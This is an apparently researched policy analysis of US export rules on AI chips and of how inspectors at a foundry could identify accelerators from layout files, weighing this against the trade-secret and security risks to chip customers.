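For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had full legal force. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration also published in January 2025. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it didn't say clearly what this meant for foundries.

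BIS removed some of the doubt on 31 May 2026 by confirming that exporters still needed licences for customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. But a front company hides such a connection. In its August letter, the House committee warned that a foundry might think it could sell bare dies to an unapproved designer elsewhere without the checks in the foundry rule. The committee believed that TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule anyway.

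BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and keeps the foundry presumption. It also gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places where AI chips themselves need a licence. These places now include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for diverted chips. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

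The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the export rules create a worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers whenever the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster reads the rules more narrowly, saying the options still open to such a designer depend on where it or its parent is located. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for companies in Israel, which can't qualify as authorized and so need full approval.

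이 (2026) reports in the ETNews article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS has sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packagers. Chipmakers had used it to process orders from designers in third countries quickly. The US government wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries, but South Korean companies worry that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms could also lose legitimate business.

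For designers who lose the packager's attestation, the transistor count may no longer help. They need either BIS to trust them or a licence. Each revision has made the test depend less on the chip and more on the company that ordered it.

### What foundries ask their customers

A foundry that makes chips for an authorized designer must report to BIS every quarter. The report contains the designer's name, address and contact person. For each category of controlled or presumed controlled chip, it also lists the product names, the quantity sold and, if the foundry knows it, the model number.

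The foundry must also complete a vetting form covering whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether the designer or anyone else in the transaction appears on a US government screening list, and whether the order has suspicious features, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Any unresolved concern is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

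These are the questions a bank might ask before opening an account. They are useful against shell companies if their papers show something odd. As BIS describes it, the form has no questions about what the circuits do, how many arithmetic units the die has, or whether the design resembles one from a blacklisted company. Foundries can ask for more than BIS requires, and TSMC seems to have become more careful. The House committee says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over concerns similar to those about Sophgo.

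The present rule would very probably have stopped Sophgo. A Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorized, so the presumption would have applied unless someone attested to a low transistor count. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a reasonable figure for a 7-nanometre process, a die reaches the 30-billion-transistor threshold at about 333 square millimetres, and Huawei's compute die is well above that size. If the rule had been applied honestly, TSMC would have had to seek a licence from BIS, and no one would have needed to open the layout to establish that.

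So the case is weaker evidence for inspecting layouts than it first appears. TSMC had the file and still made the dies, so having a layout isn't enough. But the customer's nationality and the size of the die would have been sufficient warning if the rules had required TSMC to act on them. Someone evading today's rule would more likely use a well-disguised company in a trusted country, or a small, dense die. The vetting form might expose the company, but someone would have to examine the design to recognise the die. BIS's doubts about the contracts and the difficulty of the analysis would then matter a great deal. A government could override the contracts by law, but the analysis would still be difficult.

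The export rule also doesn't require foundries to include approved designers in their quarterly reports, so the reports omit Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, which design most of the world's leading accelerators. BIS can accept this gap because it wants to know whether a chip will end up in the wrong hands, and it trusts these companies to classify their products correctly. These companies would matter most under a production limit, and each would profit from having its AI chips classified as something else.

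## What could an inspector learn about a chip's function from its layout?

With the layout file, an inspector could measure the die in minutes or spend months working out what its circuits compute. A more thorough analysis exposes more of the customer's design, so it makes sense to start with the simplest analysis and stop as soon as the answer is clear. An inspector could identify a chip like Nvidia's H100 early, because fast matrix arithmetic needs hundreds of thousands of multipliers, which take up too much space to hide.

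### Die size and transistor count

An inspector can read the dimensions of the die in any layout viewer, including free ones such as KLayout. The layer numbers usually identify the manufacturing process, since each foundry process has its own numbering. The inspector needs only the die area and the process to calculate the approximate transistor count used in the US export rules.

The file also allows a more accurate transistor count. A transistor forms where a gate line crosses a strip of active silicon, and software with the foundry's layer definitions can find these crossings. It needs to count them only once per cell, then multiply by the number of copies. The arithmetic is simple for memory. The full H100 die has 60 megabytes of level-2 cache, the memory that all its processing blocks share. Each bit takes six transistors, so the cache accounts for about 3 billion of the die's 80 billion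 transistors.

An inspector can rule out only very small dies by size alone. At the H100's performance density, a die needs about 250 square millimetres to reach the main US threshold, a TPP of 4,800, and only 82 to reach the lower threshold for dense data-centre chips. Many phone processors are larger than that. A large die is also weak evidence that a chip reaches either threshold, since some laptop processors have more transistors than an H100.

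### The floorplan

An inspector can see the floorplan, the arrangement of the large blocks on the die, by opening the top level of the file and looking for cells that appear many times. Useful reference data include annotated photographs of known chips, the foundry's catalogue of memory circuits and published standards for chip interfaces.

On a full H100 die, an inspector would find 144 copies of the same processing block, each containing four identical matrix units. Memory is easy to recognise because it consists of regular grids of tiny cells. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a wide strip of interface circuits at the edge of the die, because each stack used with the H100 has 1,024 data connections. The full die has interfaces for six stacks, although Nvidia fits most H100 products with five.

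Fast links to other processors are another clue to a chip's function, because a large AI model needs many accelerators that constantly exchange data, while a phone processor works alone. An inspector could see the circuits for these links in the floorplan and estimate their total speed from how many times the circuit is repeated. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on features such as high-bandwidth networking in consumer chips, to make these chips less useful for large clusters.

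Other kinds of chip can have some of the same features. A network switch has fast links along its edges. A Bitcoin mining chip contains hundreds of identical computing blocks, but they compute a fixed cryptographic function and can't multiply matrices. The inspector has to look inside a repeated block to find out what it does.

An inspector can't rely on cell names. Engineers tend to choose names that describe a circuit, but a customer can rename every cell without changing the chip. The customer can also flatten the file, replacing references to repeated cells with individual shapes. Software can still look for recurring patterns in those shapes. *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), describes programs that reconstruct an unknown cell library by finding common patterns in microscope images. Clean polygons from a layout file should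 be easier to compare than those images.

An automatic classifier for whole floorplans also seems possible. Karadağ and colleagues mention researchers who recognised functional blocks directly in the configuration files of programmable chips, in one case after turning the files into images. Training a similar classifier for accelerators would require many labelled layouts, which companies keep secret.

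### Extracting the netlist

To look inside a block, the inspector uses software to convert its shapes back into a netlist. The software identifies the transistors and traces every wire from layer to layer through vertical connections called vias. It then groups the transistors into logic gates, which are circuits for simple functions such as AND and OR. If the layout still contains the standard cells as separate units, the software can look up each one in the cell library and skip the grouping.

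The inspector needs the foundry's extraction rules and cell library. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the few companies able to make cutting-edge chips have significant visibility into their customers' designs. Extraction from a layout is routine, since the designer has already done it as part of the sign-off checks before tape-out, but it requires a powerful computer.

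Starting from a finished chip is much harder. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) describes how researchers remove one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and join the images into a three-dimensional layout. They then check the resulting netlist for impossible connections, such as a gate that drives the power supply, and correct the layout until the errors are gone. Only four of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed deal with chips at 22 nanometres or below, and none with the newest type of transistor. Companies may be well ahead of the published research. *CAPTIVE* (2021) lists a commercial tool that analyses chips from circuit level up to their overall function. The tool comes from TechInsights, the firm that found TSMC's dies in Huawei's products.

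Karadağ and colleagues criticise researchers for testing their methods on error-free netlists, because netlists made from photographs contain mistakes caused by dust and uneven polishing. A netlist taken from a layout file at tape-out has no such mistakes, so it is reasonable to assume an error-free netlist at that stage.

Extraction requires the customer to reveal much more. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) write in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* that a netlist is already enough to clone a circuit. The inspector could limit the exposure by extracting one copy of each repeated block instead of the whole die.

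*Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses another way to connect a layout to the chip's function, in which the inspector would rerun the design software on the designer's source code and check whether it produces the same layout. This requires access to the source code, which is even more sensitive than the netlist. The software may also produce a different result each time, and running it on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Extraction seems preferable if the only aim is to identify the chip.

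### Working out what the circuits compute

A netlist doesn't show which gates belong to a multiplier and which to a memory controller. The usual approach is to divide the gates into groups and then identify each group. Gates in the same functional unit tend to have many connections to one another and few to the rest of the chip. They also tend to be close together on the die, which an inspector with the layout can check. *CRESS* (2026) lists the further steps: finding the signals that together form a number, separating the control circuits from the data path, and matching groups of gates to a library of known circuits.

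Multipliers have a recognisable structure because, as in long multiplication on paper, the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the results. *ReVEAL* (2025) uses this structure to find the stages of a multiplier. It starts near the lowest output bits and looks for gates that depend on exactly two input bits, because these gates form the individual products. It then identifies the adders that follow with a graph neural network, a machine-learning model for networks of connected items.

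*AppGNN* (2022) explains that older programs compare groups of gates with a reference library and use formal verification to prove that a match is exact. This takes a long time for large netlists, and the programs can't recognise a variant of a circuit that isn't in the library. Failing to recognise variants is a serious weakness because accelerator designers have good reasons to use unusual multipliers.

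Graph neural networks can generalise from examples. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) reports that one such model, GNN-RE, assigned more than 80 percent of gates to the correct type of circuit in test designs that contained multipliers, adders and control logic. If the mistakes are scattered, an inspector can label a whole block by the type the model assigned to most of its gates. This wouldn't help if the model consistently confused matrix units with, say, the filters in a video processor.

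Other models provide partial answers. Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021), in *ReIGNN*, separated registers that control a circuit from those that hold data with 96.5 percent balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) claims to separate them in netlists with millions of gates. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) comes closer to the inspector's task because its model also assigns a functional category to an entire netlist. The model learns from circuits written by language models.

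It's hard to know how far to trust these figures. Karadağ and colleagues tried to repeat the work in 18 papers that had working tools and testable results, and succeeded with seven. Most of the failures were due to missing test data, so they don't show that the original results were wrong. Many researchers also used simplified netlists, in which the design software hadn't merged logic across the boundaries between units, as it usually does for real chips.

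### What language models can recover

Researchers have recently begun using language models to turn netlists back into readable code. The early attempts gave a model the whole netlist at once. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists one by Faruque and colleagues, who used small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini. Newer models do much better when given smaller tasks and a program that checks their answers.

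Efe and colleagues split each netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that updates one group of related registers. A language model rewrites each piece as short code, and a formal checker either proves the code equivalent to the piece or returns an input for which the two differ. Other agents then combine the pieces and simplify the result. The researchers removed all names from the netlists and counted a recovery as successful only if the code was provably equivalent and had over 60 percent fewer logic operators than the original. Without the limit on operators, a model could succeed by copying the gates.

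They tested 21 combinations of a model and a circuit, using Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. Their method succeeded at least once for 17 combinations, compared with six when the models received the whole netlist. The median cost with the cheapest model was less than a dollar. The final version of the method worked on circuits of up to 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an old Intel processor in one of two attempts, at a cost of about $25.

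Most of these circuits were small controllers with little resemblance to an AI chip. The closest was a 570-gate unit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, the basic operation of matrix arithmetic. An earlier version of the method recovered it completely, though the researchers report only one attempt. The final version failed on a 3,375-gate encryption circuit and, with Sonnet, even on a 111-gate controller, so size wasn't the only difficulty.

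*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on arithmetic. Its system gives a language model analysis tools, including programs that recognise common calculations and others that prove two circuits equivalent. The system recovered all 30 netlists, averaging about 6,900 gates each, from a 2022 design contest. Earlier programs without language models had solved 23 and 26 of them.

The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and computed the sum of 13 products. A matrix unit does something very similar, since each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products. Tang and colleagues also gave their system 100 circuits only as tables of inputs and outputs, and it found a high-level description for 80 of them. It recognised calculations with 16-, 8- and 4-bit floating-point numbers, the formats that AI chips use. An inspector needs to know the format because TPP depends on the bit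 length of each operation.

In one case, the automatic tools couldn't explain a circuit with many conditional sums, so the language model chose inputs that would distinguish between possible explanations. When two numbers added up to 511, the circuit used 511, but when they added up to 512, it used −512. The model inferred that the circuit stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which can't go above 511, and corrected its code.

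### From a few thousand gates to a whole accelerator

A simple logic gate needs about four transistors, so 80 billion transistors correspond to roughly 20 billion gates. That is more than 200,000 times the largest netlist Tang and colleagues recovered. Their system also handles only circuits without registers, and the netlists were already divided into separate circuits with clear inputs and outputs. No published experiment comes close to explaining an entire accelerator.

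But an inspector who wants to know the type of chip doesn't need to work out what every part does. When an H100 multiplies two 16-bit numbers, it multiplies the 11 significant bits of one by the 11 of the other. A plain multiplier for this has 121 AND gates and about 110 small adders, or around 640 gates. Both groups of researchers recovered arithmetic circuits of about this size. A matrix unit with 512 such multipliers would have at least 330,000 gates, between three and four times as many as the largest successful example.

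Proving what an AI chip's multipliers do should also be feasible. *GROOT* (2025) cites tests in which a commercial checker needed more than an hour for one type of 128-bit multiplier and over 100 hours for another, but the multipliers in AI chips are much smaller.

The hardest part is probably finding where each unit begins and ends, but the designer could help by marking every matrix unit on the floorplan and stating what it computes. The inspector would then extract the circuits of a few randomly chosen units to check the description, confirm that the others are identical copies, and look for large unmarked areas of arithmetic circuitry. Finding undeclared multipliers this way is much easier than interpreting billions of gates without guidance.

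A customer might try to disguise the arithmetic. Efe and colleagues rearranged three of their circuits without changing what they do, for example by duplicating registers, and their method still recovered them in 35 of 39 attempts. But it never recovered the original design in eight attempts on locked circuits, which have extra gates that make them work correctly only with a secret key. Some designers add these locks so that a dishonest foundry can't sell working copies. GPT-6.1-sol often guessed the key, but without a working chip or the original design, nobody could tell which guesses were right.

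An inspector could require the customer to hand over the key, but would also have to make sure that no other key enables additional arithmetic. It may be simpler to count every multiplier on the die, regardless of how the key affects it.

### From matrix units to a performance limit

Once the inspector knows what a matrix unit does, the calculation is short. Each of the H100's matrix units can perform 512 multiply-add steps per clock cycle with 16-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, so the full die can perform

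144 blocks × 4 units × 512 steps × 2 = 589,824 operations per cycle.

At 1.83 gigahertz, this comes to about 1,080 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of about 17,300. The same calculation gives the advertised 989 trillion for the 132 blocks that Nvidia enables in its fastest H100.

The layout doesn't contain the clock speed, but the inspector doesn't need it in this case. The full die would stay below a TPP of 4,800 only if its clock ran slower than about 0.51 gigahertz, little more than a quarter of the real speed. To fall outside both controlled categories, it would have to run at about 0.25 gigahertz. No customer would pay for 814 square millimetres of advanced silicon and run it that slowly except to get around a rule.

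The inspector might also find evidence in the circuits of how fast the chip is meant to run. Designers place registers between the stages of a multiplier so that each stage has less to do per cycle and the clock can run faster. These registers take up space and use power, so a designer who intended the chip to run slowly would leave many of them out.

The result is less certain for smaller dies. With the same processing blocks, the critical clock speed depends on how many of them the die has:

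| Processing blocks | Clock speed at which TPP reaches 4,800 |
|---|---|
| 144 | 0.51 GHz |
| 100 | 0.73 GHz |
| 60 | 1.22 GHz |
| 40 | 1.83 GHz |
| 20 | 3.66 GHz |

If accelerators normally run at 1 to 3 gigahertz, a die with more than about 73 of these blocks is over the threshold and a die with fewer than 25 is under it. For a die in between, the inspector needs to know the clock speed. An agreement could avoid this by limiting the number of multipliers directly. For instance, it could set the limit at 150,000 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, which is what a chip needs to reach a TPP of 4,800 at 1 gigahertz.

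*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how inspectors could determine a chip's performance if its designer gives false specifications. They could estimate it roughly by comparing the new chip with known ones. For a precise figure, they could remove the layers of a finished chip, scan them, and work out from the circuits how many operations the chip performs per cycle. They would then determine the clock speed separately, for example by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. With the layout, an inspector could count the operations per cycle before the chip is made, but would need a working sample to measure the clock speed. That measurement would apply only to the settings on that sample.

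### One die, several products

An inspector can't always determine a chip's advertised performance from its layout. Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, and analysts widely report that it uses the same die as the H100. Nvidia advertises 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H20, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower threshold of 2,400. A calculation from the layout would give a TPP about seven times as high.

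The same happens with Nvidia's AD102 die, which also has 144 processing blocks, though less powerful ones. Nvidia has sold it to gamers as the RTX 4090 and to data centres as the L40S. When the new rules stopped sales of the RTX 4090 in China, Nvidia introduced a version called the RTX 4090 D:

| Product | Blocks in use | TPP | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 142 | about 5,800 | Data centres |
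| RTX 4090 | 128 | about 5,300 | Gaming |
| RTX 4090 D | 114 | about 4,700 | Gaming, in China |

The RTX 4090 D is exempt because its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800 and Nvidia doesn't market it for data centres. If Nvidia did, the chip's performance density would put it in the controlled category. An inspector can't see from the layout how many blocks are in use or how the chip is marketed.

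A maker can disable part of a chip by burning out fuses on the die, which is usually permanent, or restrict it through software, which is less reliable. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. An inspector at tape-out can't know which method the maker will use or how well it will work.

The safest way to apply a production limit is to count everything the die could do with all its units switched on. Makers would object, because they switch off defective units in almost every large chip, and they would have to count an H20 as if it were an H100. A fairer rule could allow a lower figure if the maker later proves that the units are permanently switched off, which requires inspecting the finished chips.

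### Chiplets and programmable logic

A product made of several dies, or chiplets, could mislead a reviewer who expects matrix units and HBM interfaces on the same die. One die may contain only arithmetic units and a link to its neighbour, while another has the memory interfaces but no arithmetic units, so each looks incomplete on its own.

A chiplet can also stay below a threshold that the finished product exceeds. A die with 20 of the H100's processing blocks has a TPP of about 2,400 at 1.83 gigahertz, and four such dies in one package have about 9,600. An inspector could tell from the links at the edge of the die that it is meant to work with others, and perhaps how many neighbours it can have. But the packaging company decides how many to combine. To be safe, the inspector could classify the die by the largest package it would allow, or ask to see the package design.

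A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small circuits that its owner can configure to do almost anything. Its layout is the same whether the owner uses it for radio signals or neural networks. As Karadağ and colleagues explain, most FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory chip each time they power on.

The layout still limits how much arithmetic an FPGA can do. AMD's VU13P, one of the larger models, has 12,288 ready-made multiplier blocks. Its owner could build more from the 1.7 million configurable logic elements, but an 8-bit multiplier takes roughly 60 elements, so this would add fewer than 30,000. A chip running at 1 gigahertz needs 300,000 8-bit steps per cycle to reach a TPP of 4,800. So today's ordinary FPGAs aren't a convincing way around a limit, even though nobody can tell from the layout what their owners will use them for. Some newer models also contain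 rows of fixed AI processors, which an inspector can count like any others.

### Are AI chips "easily differentiated"?

The people who drafted one proposed AI treaty think that current AI chips are "easily differentiated" from others, such as phone processors, by their large HBM capacity and matrix circuits. Apple advertises 35 trillion operations per second for the AI circuits in its A17 Pro phone processor. If these are 8-bit operations, the chip's TPP is 280, a small fraction of 4,800. An inspector who counted the multipliers could easily tell this chip from an H100.

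HBM is a less reliable sign. The L40S, a data-centre accelerator, has none, and the start-up Groq built a chip for running AI models that uses only on-die memory. Fujitsu's A64FX, a general-purpose processor for supercomputers, does have HBM. If a production limit used HBM to define an accelerator, designers could switch to other memory and lose some speed. They would find it much harder to give up matrix arithmetic, because the chip would be of little use for AI without it.

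Gaming chips are the hardest case. Aarne and Petrie say that Nvidia's best gaming processors are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre products, and may even be better value. They would probably exempt consumer chips anyway, because a government or large company that gathered enough of them to matter would be easy to detect. But an inspector can't apply that exemption at tape-out to a die like the AD102, because the same masks produce chips for gamers and for data centres, and Nvidia can change the proportions after the inspection.

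Aarne and Petrie also see the US thresholds as evidence that a technical definition can work. They argue that after the October 2023 update, companies stopped designing chips to get around the rules, and buyers turned to smuggling. The H20 and the RTX 4090 D don't fit this account well, since Nvidia introduced both after the update and placed both just under a threshold. The thresholds did force Nvidia to sell slower products, as intended, but Nvidia could do this without designing a new die. An inspector who saw only the layouts would therefore have noticed no change.

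## What would foundry customers risk by showing their designs?

The more closely an inspector studies a layout, the more of the customer's trade secrets they learn. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A single leak can destroy it because, unlike a patent, it protects its owner only while it stays secret. Hoag calls the theft of chip designs irreversible and says there are few means of recourse.

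Customers already accept this risk when they send a layout to the foundry. An inspection would also show the layout to people the customer didn't choose, some of whom might come from a rival country.

### What the layout contains and who owns it

The floorplan reveals the chip's architecture, meaning its main blocks and how they are connected. A closer look shows how the designers built the multipliers, distributed the clock signal and supplied power. Companies rarely publish these design choices, which can make two chips with the same architecture differ in speed and power consumption.

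Inspectors could also see a chip's security features. Many chips keep their first startup instructions in read-only memory, which represents each bit by the presence or absence of a tiny shape, so someone could read the program from the layout. The layout also shows where the chip stores its secret keys and which test connections lead there. It usually doesn't reveal the keys themselves, because manufacturers normally write them into the chip after fabrication.

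Only part of this belongs to the customer. Contracts differ and are themselves confidential, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| What an inspector would see | Usual owner | What restricts disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and custom circuits | Customer | Contract between customer and foundry |
| Licensed blocks, such as processor cores | Licensor, such as Arm or Synopsys | Licence granted to the customer |
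| Standard cells and memory circuits | Foundry or library vendor | Library licence |
| Layer definitions, spacings and other process rules | Foundry | Non-disclosure agreement for the design kit |
| Corrected shapes in the mask data | Foundry | The foundry's own secrecy rules |

A customer therefore can't agree to an inspection without other companies' permission. If a chip contains blocks from a dozen licensors, the customer may need permission from each of them and from the foundry. If a service firm drew the layout, as in the supply chain that *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes, the customer would need to ask that firm too.

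Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so legislation could remove much of this obstacle. But the law has to apply where the foundry keeps the file. For most advanced chips this is Taiwan, whose National Security Act gives extra protection to "national core technologies". The government's list of these includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. Since a layout reflects the process rules, Taiwan might have to create an exemption before foreign inspectors could legally open a layout file.

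### Could a thief make the chip?

To manufacture a stolen design at another foundry, a thief would have to convert it, because the layout follows the geometric rules of one process and would fail another foundry's checks. The thief would have to extract the netlist, replace every standard cell with one from the new foundry's library, and repeat the placement and wiring. Ordinary logic survives this conversion fairly well, but the circuits that connect to high-bandwidth memory don't, because engineers tune them to the electrical behaviour of a particular process.

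An older process would also make the chip larger and probably slower. At a 7-nanometre density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the H100's 80 billion transistors would need about 889 square millimetres, more than the 858 a lithography machine can expose at once. The thief would have to leave out part of the design or split it between two dies, and would still need software to run the chip.

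A theft at Samsung suggests what stolen plans are worth without the rest of the technology. A South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung engineer to seven years in prison for illegally obtaining a 600-step manufacturing recipe for memory chips, which he said the Chinese company CXMT had planned to use. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* explains that such a recipe doesn't by itself give the thief a working process, but can save years of trial and error. The recipe also may not reveal the chip's physical design, which a thief would also want.

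A stolen layout would probably help in a similar way. Even without copying any shapes, a company that already designs accelerators could see which solutions a competitor had chosen after years of experiments. A newcomer would have much more trouble using the layout.

A rival that uses the same foundry and process could reuse whole circuits almost unchanged. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both use TSMC. But the foundry would then have both layouts, and comparing them could expose the copy. The rival would also have a lot to lose in court. Borrowing an idea is safer for the rival than copying a circuit, and harder to prove.

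*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (Lee, Wilson et al., 2026) also warns that leaked design data could lead to a flood of unreliable counterfeit chips, with safety risks for users. This seems a bigger danger for simple chips than for advanced accelerators, since anyone counterfeiting an advanced accelerator would need access to one of the few leading-edge foundries.

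### How much could a rival learn by waiting?

Competitors can take apart any chip on the market. *Best of Both Worlds* (2018) notes that a new chip typically extends earlier versions, whose layouts a foundry could recover from chips it buys. Inspecting these inherited parts discloses little that a determined competitor couldn't already learn, though analysing a design file is far cheaper than examining a modern chip under a microscope.

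No samples of the new parts exist at tape-out, and the finished product is at least several months away. In that time, a competitor who knew about the chip could change its prices, bring forward an announcement or tell its customers to wait. It would be less able to redesign its own chip, since that takes years.

Some customers would object even if nobody saw their circuits, because the chip's existence may itself be secret. For example, a cloud company developing its own accelerator may not want its current chip supplier to know. An inspector who learned only the company's name, the date and that the chip is an AI accelerator would know this secret and could use it to trade shares.

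### What an attacker or a rival state could gain

Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, write that designers are reluctant to share sensitive data because others could steal it or search it for vulnerabilities. An attacker could search a chip's layout for a forgotten test connection, or use it to work out where to aim a laser at the die to disturb a security check.

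Engineers generally try to build security that works even if an attacker knows the design, as long as the keys stay secret. Showing an inspector a chip that meets this standard adds little security risk. But some chips don't meet it, and a maker can't repair a weakness in the silicon of chips it has already sold. Knowledge of such a weakness can remain useful to an attacker for as long as people use the chip, whereas a product announcement is secret only until launch day.

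The companies with the most to lose may not make accelerators. To confirm that a large phone or network processor isn't an accelerator, a reviewer may have to examine it too. Governments would be even less willing to show chips meant for weapons or secret communications, but exempting those chips would create a category in which a state could hide accelerators.

The risks are greater if the inspectors come from a rival state. A company that steals a design wants to sell a product, but an intelligence service might want to disable another country's data centres or spy on them. It could also pass circuit techniques to its own country's chip industry. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. They call this trade-off between transparency and security the central political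 challenge for some AI agreements. In a tape-out inspection, the state accepts the trade-off, but the secrets belong to private companies in several countries.

### When Washington asked for customer data

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for their process nodes, sales, inventories and delivery times, and for each product's three largest customers and their shares of its sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Notice of Request for Public Comments*, 2021). It didn't ask for designs. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also supplied a public version.

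The request still caused an international dispute. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said its chipmakers wouldn't provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the request's scope, and an investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act or other powers to force companies to answer.

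The companies eventually compromised. TSMC submitted two restricted documents and a public questionnaire (Caixin Global, 2021), and told Reuters (2021) that its response disclosed no customer-specific information. Samsung left out customer information after consulting the Commerce Department, saying its contracts prohibited disclosing it, according to Asia Business Daily. SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, reportedly grouped its inventories by industry instead of listing each product. The South Korean government had coordinated the content of the answers with Washington beforehand, eeNews Analog reported.

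The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports more than 150 responses, including from nearly all the major producers, and describes their quantity and quality as high. The department could identify the bottlenecks without knowing who had ordered every chip. An inspector at tape-out, however, would need to see each layout, because an average of twenty wouldn't show what any one of them is for.

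The foundries' refusal in 2021 suggests that a voluntary inspection scheme would get few layouts. They might still comply with a binding law, particularly if they would otherwise lose access to American technology. The 2025 export rule has since forced them to give up, in quarterly reports, some of the information they protected in 2021.

### Who has stolen chip secrets?

Taiwan's recent prosecutions concern insiders. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC employee, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. A Taiwanese court found that he obtained TSMC's secrets through former colleagues, then photographed and copied them to help his new employer win orders. It sentenced him to ten years in prison and four other people to up to six, according to AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026).

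In July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees in a trade secret leak case, which made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). The secrets related to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A court also gave Tokyo Electron a suspended fine of about $4.8 million, though the company said nobody had found that it was involved as an organisation.

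That same month, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 documents for use at a company he had helped set up in China. They said TSMC had discovered the copying on its own and recovered every document. Reuters' *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* quotes them as calling the case Taiwan's first involving core technologies intended for use in China. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

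As far as the reports show, these men wanted TSMC's own technology, not its customers' layouts. Perhaps foundries protect layouts better, fewer people want them, or companies settle layout theft cases without publicity. The prosecutions show that people who have legitimate access, or whose friends do, can get around strong security, and that long prison sentences don't deter everyone.

### Two legal regimes for partial disclosure

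American law already has a procedure for chip designers to show their layouts to a government office. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of an original layout ten years of protection against copying. To keep that protection, the owner must register the layout with the Copyright Office within two years of first selling the chip, and deposit sample chips and images of the layout's layers.

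Under the Copyright Office's long-standing rules, an owner who claims trade secrets in a chip already on sale can withhold up to two of every five layers. The owner instead submits identifying material, such as images with the sensitive parts covered, as long as more remains visible than hidden. For an unreleased chip, the owner can withhold any layer and submit such material instead.

Hiding some layers works for the Office because it only needs enough to identify the layout in a later dispute, not to find out what the circuits do. An inspector would need to find that out, and if customers could choose which layers to hide, a customer concealing an accelerator would hide the ones that connect its multipliers.

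An inspector could instead choose which layers to see. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) discusses split manufacturing, in which one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the wiring. The first foundry sees only a "sea of largely unconnected gates", and the second sees only wiring. An inspector given the transistor layers and the lowest wiring could count transistors and examine individual multipliers without seeing the upper wiring that connects the large blocks. Someone could still guess some of the hidden connections, because layout software tends to place connected cells near each other.

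Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from many countries visit commercial chemical plants whose owners also have trade secrets. A state can refuse individual inspectors in advance. The organisation that runs the inspections gives its staff confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

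The convention also has rules for "managed access". During a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at a site in another country, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether certain listed substances are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden isn't part of a violation. When the United States ratified the convention, it added a requirement that any samples taken in the country be analysed in laboratories on its own territory.

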